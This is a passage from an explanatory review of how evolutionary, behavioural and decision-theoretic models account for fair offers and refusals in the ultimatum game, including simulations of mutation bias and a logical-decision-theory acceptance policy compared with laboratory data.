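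People lose out by asking for too little in a bargaining game and by giving more than they have to in a dictator game. Adding games to the environment therefore helps fairness only if the added games punish the right mistakes. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, also study two ways of dividing a sum, but replace the dislike of inequality with a wish to return kindness for kindness and harm for harm. Güth and Napel say that an earlier version of that model led to predictions much like their own for proposers who mind inequality more as it grows.

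Proposers in these models know the responder's preferences, so the models still require a visible disposition. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, removes this requirement by letting pairs learn as they play. Two players repeatedly claim 2.5, 5 or 7.5 out of 10 in the Nash bargaining game. Some players care only about money. Others value a deal at their own share minus a quarter of the difference between the two shares, so getting 2.5 when their partner gets 7.5 is worth only 1.25 to them.

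Fair-minded players are slower to give in than selfish ones. Suppose a player expects her partner to claim either 7.5 or 5. A selfish player settles for 2.5 once she puts the chance of a 7.5 claim above 50%, but a fair-minded one holds out until she puts it above about 71%. In Torsell's model, fair-minded players replace selfish ones over the generations, however few fair-minded players there are at first. Nobody carries a reputation from one partner to the next, but the two players in a pair do learn from each other's earlier claims, so each pair has its own short record.

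### Could chance produce fair offers?

In a small population, a strategy can spread by luck even if it earns slightly less than the others. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues argue in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* that this is enough to explain fairness. Each of their 100 simulated players has an offer and an acceptance threshold, and plays everyone else in both roles without knowing anything about them. From time to time one player dies and another leaves a copy, with higher earners somewhat more likely to be copied. Occasionally a mutation gives the newcomer a random offer and threshold instead.

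When selection is neither too strong nor too weak, offers average 30 to 50% of the sum and thresholds 20 to 35%, which are typical figures in experiments. Rand and colleagues explain the thresholds by considering rare mutations, so that at most two strategies compete at a time. Suppose one player offers and demands 30%, and the other offers and demands 20%. When the fairer player proposes, she keeps 70% and the other gets 30%. When the other proposes, she refuses and both get nothing, so she ends up ahead overall.

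Demanding more, up to half, allows a player to beat more rivals, but by a smaller margin. If x is the share that a player both offers and demands, her average lead over a random rival who also offers exactly what he demands is

2x − 3x²

This is greatest when x is one-third. If mutations are very frequent, players instead face every possible threshold at once. The chance that a responder accepts an offer of x is then x, so the proposer earns x(1 − x) on average and does best by offering half. Responders do best by accepting everything, because refusing an offer always loses money.

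With an intermediate mutation rate, offers are higher than thresholds and both are above zero. If earnings have almost no effect on who gets copied, the most common strategy in a population of 100 with a mutation rate of 3% is to offer 40% and reject anything below 20%.

Rand and colleagues also ran an ultimatum game over 40 cents with 140 people online. Those who found it harder in daily life to tell who was successful offered more and demanded more, as the model predicts if they learned their strategies under weaker selection. Those who thought first impressions were unreliable offered more but did not demand more, which also fits the model. However, each comparison rests on one question about a person's general outlook, and people who answer it differently may differ in many other ways.

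### Is the noise pushing in one direction?

Akdeniz and van Veelen object that the mutations in this model are not neutral. A mutant's offer and threshold can be anything from 0 to 1, so they average one-half. In a population where everyone offers and demands 5%, nearly every mutation is therefore an increase, which counteracts the downward pull of selection on offers and thresholds.

They reran the model with small mutations, which change an offer or threshold by at most 10 percentage points. Average offers and thresholds fell substantially. Some effect remained because, as in Andreozzi's example, proposers' mistakes cost more than responders'. Rand and colleagues had also tried small mutations and described the results as qualitatively similar, which is compatible with a large drop in the averages.

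The averages return to realistic levels if selection is weak enough, but this is hardly surprising, since with no selection at all both drift to one-half because it is the middle of the range. Weak selection also makes other predictions worse. At any moment, almost everyone in a simulated population plays alike, but the shared strategy varies widely over time. Offers and thresholds move almost independently, so the average threshold is above the average offer nearly half the time, and most bargains would then fail. In real populations, people play in many different ways, and their offers are related to what their responders will accept. Real populations also differ from each other much less than the simulated ones do.

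The slow-learning simulation by Gale and colleagues has the same bias, since its newcomers are equally likely to bring any offer or threshold. If mutations are small instead, offers stay well above the minimum only at much higher mutation rates. People who bring habits from other games have no reason to start near the local custom, but their habits would not be spread evenly from 0 to 1 either. If they already expect half when they arrive, the other games explain the fairness, and the noise only introduces it into this one.

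### Are responders just selfish and careless?

Perhaps responders want as much money as possible and sometimes press the wrong button. Economists describe such players with a quantal response equilibrium, in which people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. If a responder gets a share x by accepting, the standard formula for the chance that she does so is

1/(1 + e^(−λx))

where λ measures how well she responds to money. At an offer of zero, she loses nothing either way and accepts half the time. At any higher offer she accepts more than half the time. With λ = 8, for example, she accepts 20% of the sum about 83% of the time.

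Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled the responses from 11 studies and found that responders refused the lowest offers more often than they accepted them. Carelessness can't explain this, because it can make a selfish person refuse at random but can't make her prefer refusing.

Mistakes also fail to explain the thresholds that responders choose in advance. A higher threshold never earns a selfish responder more money, so if mistakes were the explanation, thresholds should become steadily rarer as they rise from 0 to 100%. But in eight studies that asked for thresholds, more responders chose one between 25% and 50% than one below 25%.

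The review extends this objection to every evolutionary model in which refusing only does harm, including the one by Rand and colleagues, but that step is more open to dispute. Rand and colleagues report that, provided selection was not too strong, the most common combination of offer and threshold in their simulations had a threshold above zero. Their analysis of paired strategies also shows how refusing can put a player ahead of a rival. The objection is much stronger against the idea that laboratory players are simply confused.

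A responder can gain from refusing an offer even if nobody learns anything about her from the refusal. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler modelled very small groups, in which success depends on doing better than the other members. Suppose a responder in a group of ten refuses an offer of x out of 10. She loses x, and the other nine lose 10 − x between them. Her position improves relative to their average if x is below 1. In a group of two, it improves if x is below 5, but the effect almost disappears in large groups.

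Ichinose and Sayama found that fair play could also arise when players choose with some randomness and a refusal may not end the bargain. If a responder expects the next offer to be 4, she gains on average by refusing 2 when the chance of another offer is above one-half. This resembles ordinary haggling, but it can't directly explain refusals when players know there will be no second offer.

### What if the proposer can predict the responder's reasoning?

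In all these explanations, refusing a low offer is a mistake once it has arrived, even if the disposition to refuse is useful. Under logical decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to develop, a refusal need not be a mistake. Other people may have predicted how a person would reason before she decided. Under the theory, she should therefore choose as if she were determining what her way of reasoning recommends, and take into account how that affects their predictions.

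Under the more familiar decision theories, a responder should accept 1 out of 10. In causal decision theory, she judges a choice by what it will cause, and accepting gives her 1 more than refusing. In evidential decision theory, she judges a choice by what it is evidence for, but she already knows the offer, so refusing is evidence only that she will get nothing. In logical decision theory, she also considers the offers that proposers make because they foresee her answer.

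Suppose the proposer wants only money and can predict exactly how the responder will react. He offers 1 if she would accept anything, and 9 if she would refuse anything less. But a proposer who reasons in the same way won't reward a policy whose only purpose is to exploit him. Each could try to commit before the other, and neither has an obvious advantage.

Yudkowsky suggested an informal way out. Suppose both players consider 5 fair. The responder always accepts 5 or more, and accepts a lower offer just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making it. An offer of x leaves him 10 − x if she accepts, so her chance of accepting should be slightly below

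5/(10 − x)

The responder accepts an offer of 4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer averages 4.98 by making it, slightly less than the 5 from an even split. She averages 3.32, and together they get 1.7 less than if she always accepted. This rule does less damage than always refusing 4 when the players honestly disagree about what is fair. If one player thought 5 was fair and the other 4.99, a strict rule would leave both with nothing.

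The same reasoning limits excessive demands. If a responder will take nothing below 9, the proposer can offer 9 at most about 55% of the time. The responder then averages slightly less than 5, so she gains nothing by demanding 9.

The table compares this policy with acceptance rates from one set of laboratory results.

| Offer out of 10 | Acceptance rate at which the proposer averages 5 | Acceptance rate in the laboratory | Proposer's average in the laboratory |
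|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 71.4% | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 20% | 1.80 |

Laboratory responders are close to the policy at an offer of 4 but refuse lower offers far more often. One possible reason is that some people accept low offers too readily. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 with a probability of 70%, which gives proposers an average of 4.90. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it 90% of the time instead, the average rises above 5 and offering 3 becomes profitable. The others then have to refuse more often to discourage it. But unless somebody measures how many of these more lenient responders there are, this explanation can be made to fit many different acceptance rates.

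The theory also implies that a responder should accept 2 if the experimenter has made it impossible to offer more, because no policy of hers could have produced a better offer. Most people do accept. Commitment and a concern for the proposer's intentions both predict this, so the result can't show which explanation is right.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary responder gains a reputation for toughness by pretending to enjoy refusing. A follower of logical decision theory would say that she is pretending to reason well enough not to invite low offers, so her reputation for toughness is a reputation for being rational. This changes how we judge her, but a proposer still needs some way of knowing which kind of person he is facing.

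The main difficulty in applying the theory to experiments is that it assumes players know each other's reasoning, and anonymous strangers don't. If a proposer would have offered 2 whatever the responder's policy was, she loses 2 by refusing and doesn't prevent the low offer. People may still have a good idea of how others usually respond, and may have evolved habits that resemble the recommended policy. But that doesn't make it worthwhile for any one responder to refuse low offers. Someone who accepts them gets the same offers as everyone else and ends up with more money, unless proposers can recognise her or her choice is correlated with the choices of others who reason as she does.

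The theory also needs a fair split to start from. Yudkowsky's policy protects an equal division if both players regard 5 as fair, but it would protect a division of 7 and 3 just as well if they both considered that fair.
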